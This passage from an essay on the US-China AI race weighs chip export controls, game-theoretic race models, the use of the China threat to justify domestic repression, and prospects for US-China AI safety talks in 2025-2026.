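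In November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposed American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Zvi objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to stay at the front leads other companies to race too. A country's effort to stay ahead may likewise lead other countries to race.

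### Export controls on chips

Restrictions on selling advanced chips are meant to help with both dangers. In October 2022 the United States sharply limited China's access to the best chips and the equipment for making them. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) report that officials wanted to cut off the chips used in China's military modernisation and surveillance systems. The Netherlands and Japan coordinated their own controls with Washington. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, the Biden administration went further in January 2025 with a worldwide licensing system for AI computing power, but the Trump administration withdrew it.

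Brands (2025), in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, complained that Trump was "gutting policies that might hold Beijing back". In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers. Two bills that Amodei supports, MATCH and OVERWATCH, would tighten export controls again.

Anthropic credits export controls with much of America's lead. Arguing for faster and more decisive action, Tarun Chhabra told the Senate on the company's behalf that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up (Chhabra, 2025). In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that closing loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company competes with Chinese laboratories, so it would profit from these measures.

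China is short of chips, but the shortage doesn't measure the effect of export controls, because American companies have also spent enormous sums on data centres and would probably own more chips than Chinese companies even without the controls. To measure that effect, we would have to estimate how many chips Chinese companies would have bought if there were no controls.

Some restricted technology also gets past the controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares them with CoCom, the system through which Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's list of banned goods grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. Just Security points to a similar weakness today, noting that the United States claims authority over foreign products that contain American technology but has had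 limited success enforcing it where allies' rules differ.

Controls on the best chips are a poor way to stop surveillance, because systems such as the IJOP in Xinjiang do not need a frontier data centre. They may do more to limit what large models can add to surveillance. Their main value is to slow Chinese work on the most advanced models, which could give American developers more time for safety if they chose to use it that way.

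The most serious objection is that export controls make the rivalry worse. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A 2025 FP Analytics report, cited by Bauschard, warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting.

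*Racing to the Precipice* shows how a longer lead could backfire. In its model, if the lead is 0.4 and the rival's enmity is 0.5, the leader's AI is safe 80% of the time. If export controls raise the lead to 0.5 but also raise enmity to 0.8, the chance of safety falls to about 63%. If enmity rises only to 0.55, the chance rises to about 91%. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the model cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

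Some American officials think pressure makes China more willing to talk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of America's lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). His remark is weak evidence, because he was defending his government's policy.

### China as an excuse at home

A race against an authoritarian state can also weaken freedom in the country that enters it. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* argues that executives and officials invoke China to justify an AI programme that most Americans dislike. It cites a Gallup poll in which 71% opposed data centres in their area, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which three out of four said AI companies were not doing enough to prevent serious harm. This unpopularity gives the industry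 a motive to exaggerate the threat from China, though it doesn't prove that the threat is false.

Officials can use the same reasoning to excuse repression. If losing the race means the end of democracy, they can present domestic surveillance as a defence against spies and treat engineers who report safety problems as a danger to the nation. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how easily a government can use security powers against a domestic company.

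In the original worked comparison, suppose that racing also creates a 10% chance that the winning democracy becomes an autocracy, while caution creates none. The expected loss from racing rises from 0.20 + 0.08*v* to about 0.20 + 0.15*v*, and the threshold rises from 0.53 to about 0.85. Someone who fears authoritarian rule anywhere therefore has less reason to race than someone who fears only China's.

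### Talks with Beijing

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments discussed a protocol to keep the most powerful AI models away from criminals and terrorists. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In Common Dreams's view, the meeting achieved little of substance. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay but also wanted Washington to keep its export controls.

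Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, argues that the two countries can work together without trusting each other or agreeing on the worst risks. A treaty may be out of reach, but neither government wants terrorists to get help from a model, wherever it was built. IFP also recommends modest first steps, in which the two countries would use their dialogue to write guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to check compliance.

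Others want something closer to Cold War arms control. Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, says the world has neither the doctrine nor the agreements that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. According to Huxiu's Chinese summary, *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), he, Eric Schmidt and Lisa Klaassen suggest in an October *Foreign Affairs* essay that limits on models capable of cyberattacks or biological design could ease tensions, but they expect them to be hard to supervise.

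The New Indian Express makes the same point about Amodei's hope for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but allowed underground tests, which they could not detect. An AI training its own successor would be as hard to detect from outside as an underground test.

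The newspaper also describes a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the best choice depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and doubt about whether the prize exists. Under some conditions both players pause, and under others both race. Sometimes both would prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the remaining case, which in the newspaper's view fits Amodei's essay, the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up.

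In that model, the follower stops racing when it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it runs short of chips. If this is right, showing China evidence of dangerous behaviour in American models could slow the race more than another round of export controls. The new incident channel could be used to share such evidence, but American companies would have to admit their failures to a rival government, and Chinese officials would have to believe them.
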